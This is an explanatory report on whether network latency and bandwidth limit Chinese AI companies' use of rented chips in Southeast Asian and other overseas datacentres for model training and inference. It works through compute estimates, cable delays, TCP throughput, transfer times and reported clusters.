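# Network latency and China's use of overseas datacentres for AI training and inference

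## The disagreement over latency and what it is about

Training and running large AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, housed together in datacentres. Chinese AI companies use chips in China and also abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. They operate the overseas chips over a network and usually rent them. Analysts call these overseas chips remote-access compute. This stock grew because US export rules stop Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, from selling its best products to Chinese buyers, but until November 2026 did not restrict most renting. How useful the rented chips are depends partly on latency, the time a signal takes to travel from one place to another over a network. Analysts disagree about how much latency matters.

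The disagreement became public in April 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Aqib Zakaria estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese companies could access about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents abroad, the largest source in his tally, out of about 2.8 million in total. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by peak speed.) But he wrote that, because of latency, Chinese companies "likely cannot utilize this compute pool for large-scale training purposes".

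A reader objected in the comments that latency between China and overseas datacentres should not be a barrier to training at all, and in most cases should not be the main obstacle to inference (running a trained model to produce answers). The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger problem. Zakaria replied at ChinaTalk that latency was still "a real issue" and that data law was another big barrier. Neither quantified the delay or said how the training would be arranged.

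The disagreement matters because training new frontier models requires leading-edge chips. Zakaria noted that the overseas sites hold such chips, which are far more powerful than those China makes or can legally import. If latency rules out training on them, China's capacity to build frontier models is much smaller than the headline total suggests. If it doesn't, renting has let Chinese labs get around the export controls where they were meant to be most restrictive.

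### How many chips are at stake

Zakaria called his remote-access figure "the mother of all uncertainties". He started from the clusters that Chinese companies have built or leased abroad and gave each a range of possible sizes. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and adds the values up to produce a distribution of totals. The median was 1,026,000 and the range was 600,000 to 1.8 million. He had confirmed chip counts for a few sites. The biggest variable was a single cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. For datacentres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, he used tender documents and other reports. Finally, he applied a multiplier, necessarily a judgement, for access that nobody has discovered yet.

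A single newly reported case can substantially change the estimate from a model of this kind. In a similar simulation of chips smuggled into China in 2025, Zakaria's median was 240,000 H100-equivalents before prosecutors' allegations about executives at the server maker Supermicro became public. Adding that case raised the median to 312,000.

His colleague Nick Corvino tried to check the overall total without seeing Zakaria's number. In ChinaTalk's companion article on demand, he estimated how much work China's AI systems do and how many chips that work requires. Inference required 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumed that inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which gives about 431,000 installed. Adding 128,000 for training gave a minimum of roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only a fifth of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, which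 gave a total of 2.8 million.

The match offers only limited reassurance because it depends on Corvino's assumption of 20 percent. If he had assumed 10 percent, he would have got 5.6 million, and 30 percent would have given 1.9 million. He considered that whole range plausible. A count of workloads also doesn't show which country the chips are in, so it cannot confirm the estimate of a million chips abroad.

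King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated the overseas pool by looking at the companies that rent chips out. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025, then subtracted those that went to China or to firms with no cloud business, and those that American frontier labs use. After some further deductions, about 9 million remained. This is an upper bound because it includes every chip on the rental market, whoever rents it. The lower bound is 670,000, the total of Chinese rentals reported by journalists or disclosed by companies. King thought the true figure was probably near the lower bound, provided the reports are accurate.

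The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also projects that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, which took the figures from Nikkei Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, gives the absolute numbers: 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 out of 4.6 million, rising to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million. Those work out at 22 and 32 percent, roughly consistent with the Business Standard figures. The institute also estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, a ratio that already includes what the Chinese labs rent, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

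By November ChinaTalk had rebuilt its model. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowers the share abroad to about a fifth, although the rented clusters total roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than in April.

| Estimate | For | Abroad (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply side | April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | over a third |
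| King | May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million, low end likelier | | |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | about a quarter |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | about a third |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million (implied) | about a fifth |

Most estimates for 2026 put about a million chips abroad, but the shares differ because the totals do. Smuggling is one reason the totals are uncertain. Zakaria put all smuggled compute at 452,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put it at 660,000 and did not rule out 1.6 million. The rough agreement on a million also deserves some caution, because ChinaTalk and King drew on much the same press reports and the same Epoch AI data. All the 2026 figures describe a stock of chips that built up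 before the US licensing rule of November 2026, which may shrink it.

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, and leave out memory, which matters a great deal in inference. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200, yet Zakaria judged it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. The figure of a million H100-equivalents is therefore a fair first measure of how much training the overseas chips could do, but it is less reliable for estimating how many users they could serve.

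### Latency, bandwidth and the training step

Latency is different from bandwidth, the number of bits a link can carry per second, and a link can have both high latency and high bandwidth. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Moving data by plane has very high latency, many hours at best, but also very high bandwidth.

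A simple formula keeps the two apart. If a task needs *n* exchanges across the border, each of which must finish before the next can start, and has to move *V* bits in total, the time it spends on the network is roughly

*T* = *n* × *R* + *V* / *B*

where *R* is the round-trip time (how long a message takes to reach the other end and an answer to come back) and *B* is the bandwidth. Latency enters only through the first term, and bandwidth only through the second.

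On a link with a round trip of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second, a typed question of 10 kilobytes needs one round trip, and its bits take 8 millionths of a second to pass. Practically the whole wait is latency, so a faster link would save nothing. A one-terabyte file takes 800 seconds on the same link and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, while halving the latency would make no noticeable difference. Real links perform worse than the formula predicts because some packets are lost and have to be sent again, which lowers the bandwidth a connection achieves. Good software can also do better than the formula by letting the chips calculate while data is still on its way.

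The values of *n* and *V* in AI work depend on how training works. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In one training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, measure its errors, and compute a gradient, which is a list of adjustments with one entry for every parameter. They then apply the adjustments. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times. It also splits each batch across many copies of the model, which have to combine their gradients, or their parameters will diverge. This exchange is called synchronisation. Inference doesn't need it because the parameters stay fixed. A user sends some text and the model sends an answer back, piece by piece.

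All the arithmetic here assumes a round trip of 70 milliseconds between China and the overseas site, a link of 10 or 100 gigabits per second, a model of one trillion parameters, and training steps of 10 seconds. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular company's model or cable. A longer route or a shorter step would change the results.

In the reference case, one round trip takes 0.7 percent of the time of a training step. If the datacentres on either side of the border had to wait for each other once per step, latency alone would barely slow training, but about 140 waits in a row would double the length of the step. Whether latency prevents training therefore depends on what crosses the border during a step, which neither Zakaria nor his reader specified.

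### Four ways to use chips abroad

A company can run a whole training job in one overseas cluster. It sends the data beforehand, either by cable or on drives carried in a suitcase. During the job, engineers in China send commands and read progress reports, and afterwards the company copies the finished parameters back to China. The gradients never leave the site, so no training step has to wait for the link to China. This means *n* is zero for the training steps, and the reader's objection looks right.

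The behaviour of Chinese companies supports the same conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's November article is also hard to reconcile with the April claim. In that article, rented clusters make up a third of the compute on which Chinese labs can train their most advanced models. This figure includes only clusters that meet a 2,000-chip threshold, and rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

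The network could well be decisive, however, if a single training run is split between China and a site abroad. Each side would hold a copy of the model, and if the copies synchronise at every step, a trillion-entry gradient has to cross the border every 10 seconds. Judging by the formula, the volume of data may be a bigger problem than the delay. Engineers have also found ways to synchronise less often. In a July 2026 report excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Rafael Andersson Lipcsey and Maximilian Negele of the research organisation RAND wrote that frontier training had until recently needed a single site, and that techniques for joining distant datacentres have matured rapidly since 2023.

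Their subject was Europe, where pooling clusters makes sense because many are too small for frontier work on their own. A Chinese company renting abroad has less reason to pool them. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Perhaps Zakaria meant that nobody can combine the million chips abroad with the 1.8 million in China into a single machine. That claim would be much easier to defend, but it would only limit how much of the two stocks could be used together in one training run. Each could still train models separately.

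Some work falls between these two arrangements because several sites can share it without staying closely synchronised. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and learns from their scores. One site can generate rollouts while another does the learning. Sites can also produce synthetic training text, or run separate experiments and compare the results afterwards. They send batches of text, scores and occasionally an updated copy of the model across the border, and a delay of 70 milliseconds is very small compared with the minutes or hours that each batch takes to produce. The demand for such work is also substantial. In his estimate of demand, Corvino allowed about 50 million H100-equivalent hours a year for research and experiments outside the main training runs.

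Companies can also use chips abroad to answer users' requests. In the reference case, the round trip adds 70 milliseconds to the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Later pieces arrive at their normal pace. At least one Chinese lab, Moonshot, seems ready to accept a longer route. It has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips in Europe to serve its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. That is weak evidence about users in China, since many of Moonshot's customers may live elsewhere. The reader's other point, about data law, applies more directly to serving users in China than to training, because a company can train on data that contains no Chinese user records, but a chatbot that runs abroad has to receive every question its users type.

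## Delay, loss and bandwidth on the links out of China

The reference case assumes a round trip of 70 milliseconds and a link of 10 or 100 gigabits per second. Geography sets a minimum for the delay. The link's speed depends mostly on the kind of connection a company buys, and an ordinary internet connection out of China can run at a tiny fraction of the cable's capacity.

### Distance and detours

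Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 5 microseconds per kilometre, the figure used in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore in a straight line, so a signal in ordinary fibre takes at least 19 milliseconds each way, or 38 for the round trip. From Beijing, about 4,500 km away, the minimum round trip is 45 milliseconds. The figures for neighbouring Johor are nearly the same.

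Real routes are slower, mainly because they are longer. Switching equipment adds very little delay. Epoch AI estimates that a datacentre's switches add around 28 microseconds, as much as 6 km of fibre would. But cables rarely take the shortest path. On land they follow railways, highways and pipelines, according to Brodsky's *It's Time To Learn About Latency*, and at sea planners route them around fishing grounds, anchorages and earthquake zones. Two cables between the same coasts can therefore have quite different delays. TeleGeography's *Latency* reports a gap of as much as 30 milliseconds across the Atlantic, and warns buyers to include the delay between the landing station and the datacentre.

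A cable due to open between Vietnam and Singapore at the end of 2030 shows how much delay a detour can add. It will take a direct route of about 1,200 km, and its builders expect a round trip of 12 milliseconds, in line with a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometre each way. This round trip is about half the current average between the two countries, according to Elangovan in *Viettel-Singtel consortium breaks ground on sub-marine cable connecting Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore*.

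Politics also lengthens some routes. China requires permits for cables through waters it claims, so the planners of several new systems have avoided the South China Sea, according to CSIS's *The Strategic Future of Subsea Cables*. Mauldin's *The Subsea Cold War* (2023) lists US delays and refusals for cables that land in China or have Chinese owners.

Traffic also has to leave China through an approved gateway, which may not be on the way. At the end of 2021, the three state carriers ran full-service gateways only in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, according to a 2022 development plan for the port city of Shantou by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Shantou has its own cable landing station, but its traffic had to travel to the Guangzhou gateway and back before going out to sea. The planners used theoretical values from the carrier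 China Unicom to estimate that a local gateway would save about 12 milliseconds.

### Round-trip times

Latency figures are firmer for Hong Kong, where many of the cables to Southeast Asia land, than for the mainland cities. *Hong Kong → Singapore RTT* reports a measured round trip of 30.9 milliseconds with no packet loss on 20 October 2026. That is 22 percent longer than the straight-line minimum for fibre, 25.2 milliseconds. Readings taken moments apart ranged from under 30 to over 34 milliseconds. China Telecom Americas' *10G GWL Promotion Cable List* (2021) lists 36.2 milliseconds as the delay the carrier promises customers who lease capacity on the same route.

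The table sets such figures beside the minimum from three mainland cities, calculated from straight-line distances at 5 microseconds per kilometre.

| Destination | Minimum from Beijing (ms) | Minimum from Shanghai (ms) | Minimum from Guangzhou (ms) | Published figure from Hong Kong (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore or Johor | 45 | 38 | 26 | 30.9 measured, 36.2 promised (Singapore) |
| Tokyo area | 21 | 18 | 29 | 42.9 promised |
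| Dubai | 58 | 64 | 58 | |
| Frankfurt | 78 | 88 | 90 | |
| San Jose, California | 96 | 99 | 112 | 149.5 promised |

The mainland columns are lower bounds, and times in practice should be longer. Adding the overland journey to the Hong Kong measurement gives a rough estimate for Singapore. If the fibre on land is 1.5 times as long as the straight line, the round trip takes about 60 milliseconds from Beijing and 50 from Shanghai. The reference case's 70 milliseconds is then slightly too high for a good private line, and more so for a company in Guangdong, but it may well be too low for the public internet.

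Straight-line distance is a poor guide to the delay between Shanghai and the Gulf, because a sea cable normally passes near Singapore before it turns west. Even along straight lines, those two legs add up to nearly 97 milliseconds, about 50% more than the minimum in the table. Traffic to Frankfurt can go by land or by sea. China has overland fibre links with 12 of its neighbours, and a path through Central Asia can stay much closer to the straight line than one through the Suez Canal.

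A more precise figure, 32.7 milliseconds between Shantou and Singapore, has circulated in 2026. *"Experts" wrong again*, a newsletter post by kdwalmsley, gives the figure without a source. The post links to a China Daily article, *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (Cheng, 2026), which mentions a "low-latency direct node to Singapore" but gives no number. The figure's origin is unknown. It could have started as a calculation like those in the 2022 plan for Shantou, which compares delays from the city using China Unicom's theoretical values, but this is a guess.

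The figure of 32.7 milliseconds is at least physically plausible. Shantou is about 2,800 km from Singapore, so the minimum round trip is 28 milliseconds, and 32.7 would correspond to 3,270 km of fibre. But the figure would apply to a direct cable from Shantou, which is on the coast, and a company in Beijing would have to add the delay between Beijing and Shantou. Both sources also concern the opposite trade, in which servers in China answer users in Southeast Asia.

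An official of Shanghai's Lingang free-trade area cited dedicated lines to Hong Kong, Tokyo and Singapore with latency "as low as 23 milliseconds", according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub for Token Services*. If that is a round-trip figure, it can't be for Singapore, because light in ordinary fibre needs 38 milliseconds to get there and back. It could be the round trip to Tokyo or Hong Kong, or possibly the one-way delay to Singapore.

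### How delay and loss slow a connection

Latency and bandwidth, which the first section treated as separate, are linked for a single connection over the internet because of how computers recover from lost data.

Most file transfers use a protocol called TCP, which limits how many packets the sender can have in transit at once. A sender that has reached this limit, called the window, must wait for the receiver to confirm some packets before it sends more. In the classic version of TCP, the window grows by one packet per round trip and halves whenever a packet goes missing, because the sender treats the loss as a sign that the network is full.

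This rule determines the average speed. Suppose the window peaks at *W* packets. It then swings between *W*/2 and *W*, with an average of 3*W*/4, and needs *W*/2 round trips to climb back after a loss. In that time the sender transmits about 3*W*²/8 packets. If a share *p* of packets goes missing, one loss occurs for every 1/*p* packets, so 3*W*²/8 = 1/*p* and *W* = √(8/(3*p*)). Multiplying the average window by the packet size *S* and dividing by the round-trip time *R* gives

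throughput ≈ 1.22 × *S* ÷ (*R* × √*p*)

A standard packet carries 1,460 bytes of data. With a round trip of 70 milliseconds and a loss rate of 0.01 percent, the formula gives about 20 megabits per second, or 0.2 percent of the capacity of a 10-gigabit link. If the loss rate rises to 1 percent, the speed drops to 2 megabits per second. Between two datacentres in the same city, with a round trip of 1 millisecond and a loss rate of 0.01 percent, the connection would reach 1.4 gigabits per second.

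The long route does so much worse because recovering from a lost packet takes longer. To fill a 10-gigabit link with a 70-millisecond round trip, the window has to hold about 60,000 packets. One lost packet cuts the window to 30,000, and growing it back by one packet per round trip takes 35 minutes. A single classic connection could keep such a link full only if it lost no more than about one packet in 2.4 billion.

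The bandwidth-delay product is the amount of data in transit at any moment. For the reference case it is 10 gigabits per second × 70 milliseconds, or about 88 megabytes, and at 100 gigabits per second it is 875 megabytes. The sender has to keep all of this data in memory in case some needs to be resent. If the software sets aside only 6 megabytes, one connection can't exceed about 690 megabits per second, even if no data is lost. Someone who knows about this limit can fix it by changing a setting.

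The simplest way to make up for packet loss is to open many connections at once. At 20 megabits per second each, about 500 connections would fill a 10-gigabit link, provided that congestion isn't causing the losses. If the link is already full, extra connections mostly take capacity from other users and raise the loss rate. Newer versions of TCP also recover faster than the formula implies. Google's BBR, for example, estimates the speed and delay of the path directly and does not slow down for every lost packet. A competent engineering team can therefore get far higher speeds from the same link than the formula predicts for an untuned transfer.

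### Measurements across the border

Congestion and state filtering both cause packet loss on public internet traffic crossing China's border. The traffic passes through a small number of gateways, whose routers discard packets when more arrive than they can forward, typically in the evening when people are at home. The state's filtering equipment can also drop packets or send forged messages that end a connection, which is especially disruptive for a transfer that takes hours.

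On 17 October 2025, 17CE (2025), a Chinese website-testing service, recorded how long 111 probes in 31 provincial-level regions took to fetch a 3.4-kilobyte page from a server in Singapore. The average was 1.23 seconds, almost all of it spent before the download began, on looking up the server's address, opening a connection and waiting for the response. If the times are cumulative, as they appear to be, opening the connection took a quarter of a second on average, although it needs only one round trip and should have taken well under 100 milliseconds. Some probes never got through.

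The test covered one server on one morning, and outliers affect the averages. A probe in Lanzhou, in the north-west, took more than five seconds just to look up the address. Losing the opening packet also adds about a second, because the sender waits that long before resending it, so a few losses could account for much of the quarter-second. Still, the test shows that a page can be slow to arrive even when it is too small for bandwidth to matter.

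Measurements of sustained speed look better but vary widely. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) reports tests, run from three places in China, of commercial services that relay subscribers' traffic abroad. The median speed was 209 megabits per second for popular services and 104 for the others. The fastest reading, taken at noon, was 298. But 15 percent of readings were below 1 megabit per second, and most of these came from four providers.

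Speed also varied with price. Cheap services had a median of 46 megabits per second, mid-priced ones 197 and expensive ones 177, with the expensive services being the most consistent. The differences between providers suggest that the border doesn't impose a uniform speed on everyone and that customers can buy a good route. The researchers measured only relays with a round trip below 100 milliseconds, so their results somewhat overstate the network's performance. The results also can't show how much of the slowness came from filtering and how much from congestion, because a speed test can't separate the two. A single fast reading at noon also doesn't establish how speeds change over the day.

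The public network was much worse in 2003. *Monitoring the Digital Divide* reported that the PingER monitoring project found a median packet loss of 1.1 percent and a median round trip of 263 milliseconds that year for the part of Asia that includes China. The TCP formula gives a throughput of about half a megabit per second for those values.

The highest bandwidth measured in the 2026 study was equal to only 3 percent of a 10-gigabit link. A company would struggle to move large files over connections like these, whatever the latency.

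### Leased lines, cables and prices

Companies with a lot of data to move can avoid the public internet by leasing a private line, which reserves a fixed capacity between two places. Other traffic can't use that capacity, so loss is normally very low, but the delay still depends on the route. China Telecom's 2021 list advertised 10-gigabit lines as a standard product, so the lower figure in the reference case is not unusual.

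Private lines also have more ways out of the country. By the end of 2021, 12 Chinese cities had regional gateways in addition to the full-service ones. Shenzhen's mainly handled private lines to Hong Kong, and Shantou's new one was meant for private lines from eastern Guangdong to Southeast Asia and the Pacific. For smaller firms, the Shantou plan proposed a dedicated channel to carry a business park's internet traffic straight to the Guangzhou gateway.

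The submarine cables have plenty of capacity. In 2022, nine international cables landed in mainland China, and Chinese carriers had more than 100 terabits per second of capacity on them, according to the China Academy. A 100-gigabit line would use 0.1 percent of that. The total excludes cables that land only in Hong Kong, so China's full international capacity was larger.

Cable capacity has grown since then. The Asia Link Cable, a 6,200 km system led by China Telecom, reached Hong Kong in May 2026. It can carry more than 325 terabits per second, including over 100 of new capacity for China Telecom, according to Sputnik's *How China's Sub-Sea Mega-Cable is Reshaping Asia's Digital Map* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet that clearly favours the project, but if its figures are right, this cable alone has given China Telecom as much capacity as all the Chinese carriers had on the mainland's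 cables four years earlier.

Other cables cover the same region. The Asia Direct Cable, 9,400 km long, landed at Shantou in 2023. Shantou Daily's *Asia Direct Cable Successfully Lands Shantou* (2023) gives its capacity as 20 terabits per second, probably for a single pair of fibres, since each pair in the Asia Link Cable carries 26 terabits per second. The SEA-H2X cable runs from Singapore to Hong Kong with a branch to the Chinese island of Hainan, and its main trunk has eight fibre pairs, according to HKTDC's *South East Asia Hainan Hong Kong Express (SEA-H2x)* (2025). Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese firm launches Hong Kong-Cambodia cable link as mainland leverages city* that China Unicom added a link between Hong Kong and Cambodia in July 2026.

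Ample capacity in the submarine cables does not guarantee ample capacity at the gateway onshore. Shantou's gateway opened in October 2021 with a total planned bandwidth of 100 gigabits per second. One customer with the larger line in the reference case would have used all of it. The landing station next to it is also a potential weak point, because it carries about 52 percent of mainland China's international outbound bandwidth, according to UDN's *算力出海不只概念 陸首個Token出海算力集群啟用*, a Taiwanese news report from November 2026. Local officials have an interest in a high figure, but if it is even roughly right, an accident at the station would slow traffic well beyond Guangdong.

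Carriers seldom publish their prices. In March 2025 a broker's post, *APG Cable Pricing* (2025), offered a 100-gigabit line between Singapore and Japan for $15,500 a month on a one-year contract, with a round trip below 63.3 milliseconds. The broker admitted that the cable had a poor reliability record and told buyers to get a second line on a different route, which would bring the total to $31,000 a month if it cost the same.

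For comparison, renting 2,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $2.9 million a month, so the two lines would add around 1 percent. A line that ends in mainland China probably costs more, because buyers there can choose only among the three state carriers. The network would become a large part of a big cluster's bill only if the line cost many times more.

### How long a transfer takes

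The time to move a file across the border is

*t* = *V* / *B*ᵤ + *R*

This is the first section's formula for a task with a single exchange, except that *B*ᵤ is the usable bandwidth, the speed the transfer achieves, rather than the link's nominal speed. The two are close on a well-run private line, so later examples use the nominal speeds of 10 and 100 gigabits per second. On the public internet, usable bandwidth may be the speed of a single TCP connection. The table assumes a round trip of 70 milliseconds.

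| Size | One TCP connection, 20 Mbps | Private line, 10 Gbps | Private line, 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 0.07 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte | 6.7 minutes | 0.9 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 1 terabyte | 4.6 days | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 petabyte | 12.7 years | 9.3 days | 22 hours |

The two terms are equal when *V* is the bandwidth-delay product, *B*ᵤ × *R*. On the 10-gigabit line, delay accounts for most of the wait for transfers smaller than about 88 megabytes, and bandwidth for larger ones.

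## Training a whole model in one overseas cluster

The simplest way to use rented chips abroad, and apparently the commonest, is to keep the entire training job at one site.

### What crosses the border and what stays

The company signs a lease with the datacentre's operator and receives login details. Its engineers copy the training data to storage at the site, upload the much smaller training program and start the job with a command. The chips then read data from that storage, compute gradients and combine them over the cluster's own network. The round trip to China is about 2,500 times longer than the delay in the cluster's switches, but it doesn't slow training because the chips never have to wait for it.

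Training generates far more data inside the datacentre than leaves it. At 10 seconds a step, a 60-day run has about 518,000 steps. In each step, every copy of the model produces a gradient with a trillion entries, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits per entry. Over the whole run, a single copy generates about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of gradients, which stay inside the building. At the end, one 2-terabyte set of parameters leaves the site.

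While the job runs, the engineers in China monitor readings such as the model's error and the state of the chips. Each training step lasts 10 seconds, so even a megabyte of readings per step would need only 0.8 megabits per second. A command to stop the job arrives in about 35 milliseconds, a small fraction of a step. If the link fails for an afternoon, training continues, but the engineers can't monitor it. The cluster also saves checkpoints to its own storage at intervals, so a crash destroys only the work since the last save. The checkpoints don't have to leave the site.

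Lennart Heim of RAND said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that companies don't need to keep AI chips on their own premises, because they can use them remotely from anywhere. He was worried about gaps in export controls, and he treated remote use as technically ordinary.

### How long the data and the model take to move

The table applies the transfer formula to five loads. The finished model has a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger because it also holds the optimiser's state (running averages that the training software keeps for every parameter). With a common optimiser and 32-bit numbers, that comes to about 12 bytes per parameter. The text corpus has 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at 4 bytes each. The multimodal corpus, which adds images and video, is assumed to be 10 petabytes.

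| Load | Size | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Checkpoint with optimiser state | 12 TB | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |
| Data set of 80 TB | 80 TB | 7.4 days | 18 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Text corpus | 120 TB | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Multimodal corpus | 10 PB | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days |

Increasing the round-trip time from 5 to 200 milliseconds adds about a fifth of a second to each of these times. The largest relative increase, for the finished model on the 100-gigabit line, is 0.1 percent. A datacentre in Frankfurt would be about as good for this purpose as one in Johor if the bandwidth were the same.

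Latency matters again if the engineers rely on a single classic TCP connection. At 0.01 percent packet loss, it would carry 285 megabits per second with a 5-millisecond round trip, but 7 megabits per second with a 200-millisecond round trip. Sending the 80 terabytes would take 26 days at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one.

Small files cause a similar problem. Suppose the 80 terabytes consist of 80 million one-megabyte files, and the copying program waits for the receiving end to confirm each file before it sends the next. At 70 milliseconds per file, the waiting alone takes 65 days. Packing the files into a few thousand large archives before copying them reduces the wait to minutes.

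Sending training text overseas is therefore no obstacle for a company with a decent private line. Much of the text doesn't have to be sent from China, since a machine in Malaysia can download public web pages directly.

Uploading 10 petabytes of images and video takes 93 days at 10 gigabits per second. If a company rented 2,400 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each and left them idle during the upload, it would waste about $10.7 million. A sensible company would avoid this by sending the data before the lease on the chips begins, leasing a 100-gigabit line, or shrinking the video in China first. It could also train while the data is still arriving. A 90-day run that reads the whole corpus once needs an average of 10.3 gigabits per second, so a line slightly faster than 10 gigabits could keep up if the company shuffles the data before sending it.

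### Eighty terabytes by plane

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) gave the fullest account of the four engineers who flew to Malaysia in early March 2025 with suitcases of hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The roughly 300 servers available to them would contain about 2,400 chips, at the usual eight per server. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

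Their estimate that an internet transfer would take months is plausible for a public connection out of China, since 80 terabytes takes about two months at 120 megabits per second. At 209 megabits per second, the median speed of the popular relay services tested in 2026, the transfer would have taken 35 days. A private line of 1 gigabit per second would have needed about a week. If the journey took 24 hours from door to door, the suitcases moved data at 7.4 gigabits per second, not counting the time to fill and empty the drives.

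The case is therefore evidence that the connection this company had, or was willing to pay for, had low bandwidth. It is not evidence that latency prevents training, because the delay from travelling by plane was far longer than the latency of any cable, and the engineers still came back with a model. It also doesn't show that other Chinese companies lack fast links.

Huang and Lin do not explain why the company didn't lease a line, so the two explanations here are guesses. The company had used the same datacentre the previous July, and for a couple of jobs a year, a line on an annual contract would have been idle most of the time. Secrecy may also have mattered, because leasing a line from a state carrier would have left records. The engineers spread the drives over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, and when the datacentre asked the company to work through a Malaysian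 entity, it registered one with three local directors.

The story also had consequences in Malaysia. The government was checking it within a week, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### Which companies train abroad

Much larger companies than this one have moved training out of China. The Carnegie Endowment's statement about Alibaba and ByteDance matches a Financial Times story of November 2025, which The Irish Times ran as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Two people with direct knowledge said offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20. The companies typically leased datacentres owned and run by non-Chinese firms. A year later, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times reported that many Chinese labs had trained through sites in places like Malaysia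 and Indonesia.

South China Morning Post's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* lists cheap electricity and legal access to advanced chips among Malaysia's attractions. The head of a Malaysian industry association estimated that running a datacentre there costs 30 percent less than in Singapore. He also thought that Chinese companies were now investing mainly to train AI models and store the data their systems generate. Nobody in these articles mentions network delay as a drawback, but this is only weak evidence that it isn't one, since the reporters may not have asked.

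The largest reported cluster is more than 200 times the size of the smallest. The table below compares how long each would take to train a trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the job needs 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimates assume that an H100 sustains 40 percent of its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that one chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation equals 2.5 H100s.

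| Site | Chinese user | Chips | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, hard-drive case | unnamed developer | about 2,400, assumed H100s | 6 years |
| Jakarta | INF Tech | about 2,300 Blackwell | 2.5 years |
| Japan and Australia | Tencent | up to 15,000 Blackwell | 4.6 months |
| Malaysia, planned | ByteDance | about 36,000 Blackwell | 2 months |
| Several Oracle sites | Tencent | about 100,000, assumed H100s | 7 weeks |
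| Nusajaya campus, Johor | not public | 584,000 H100-equivalents | 9 days |

These times assume that all the chips in a row form one cluster, which is wrong for both of Tencent's rows. They also assume a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent large models are sparse, and one that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token would take about a tenth of the time to train. INF Tech's small cluster could train such a model in three months.

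INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has the cluster whose ownership journalists have traced most completely. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*, the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 chips each for about $100 million, after the server maker Aivres helped it find INF as a customer. Workers were installing the racks in October 2025. INF meant to train models for finance and for scientific research such as drug discovery, so it was not trying to build a frontier model.

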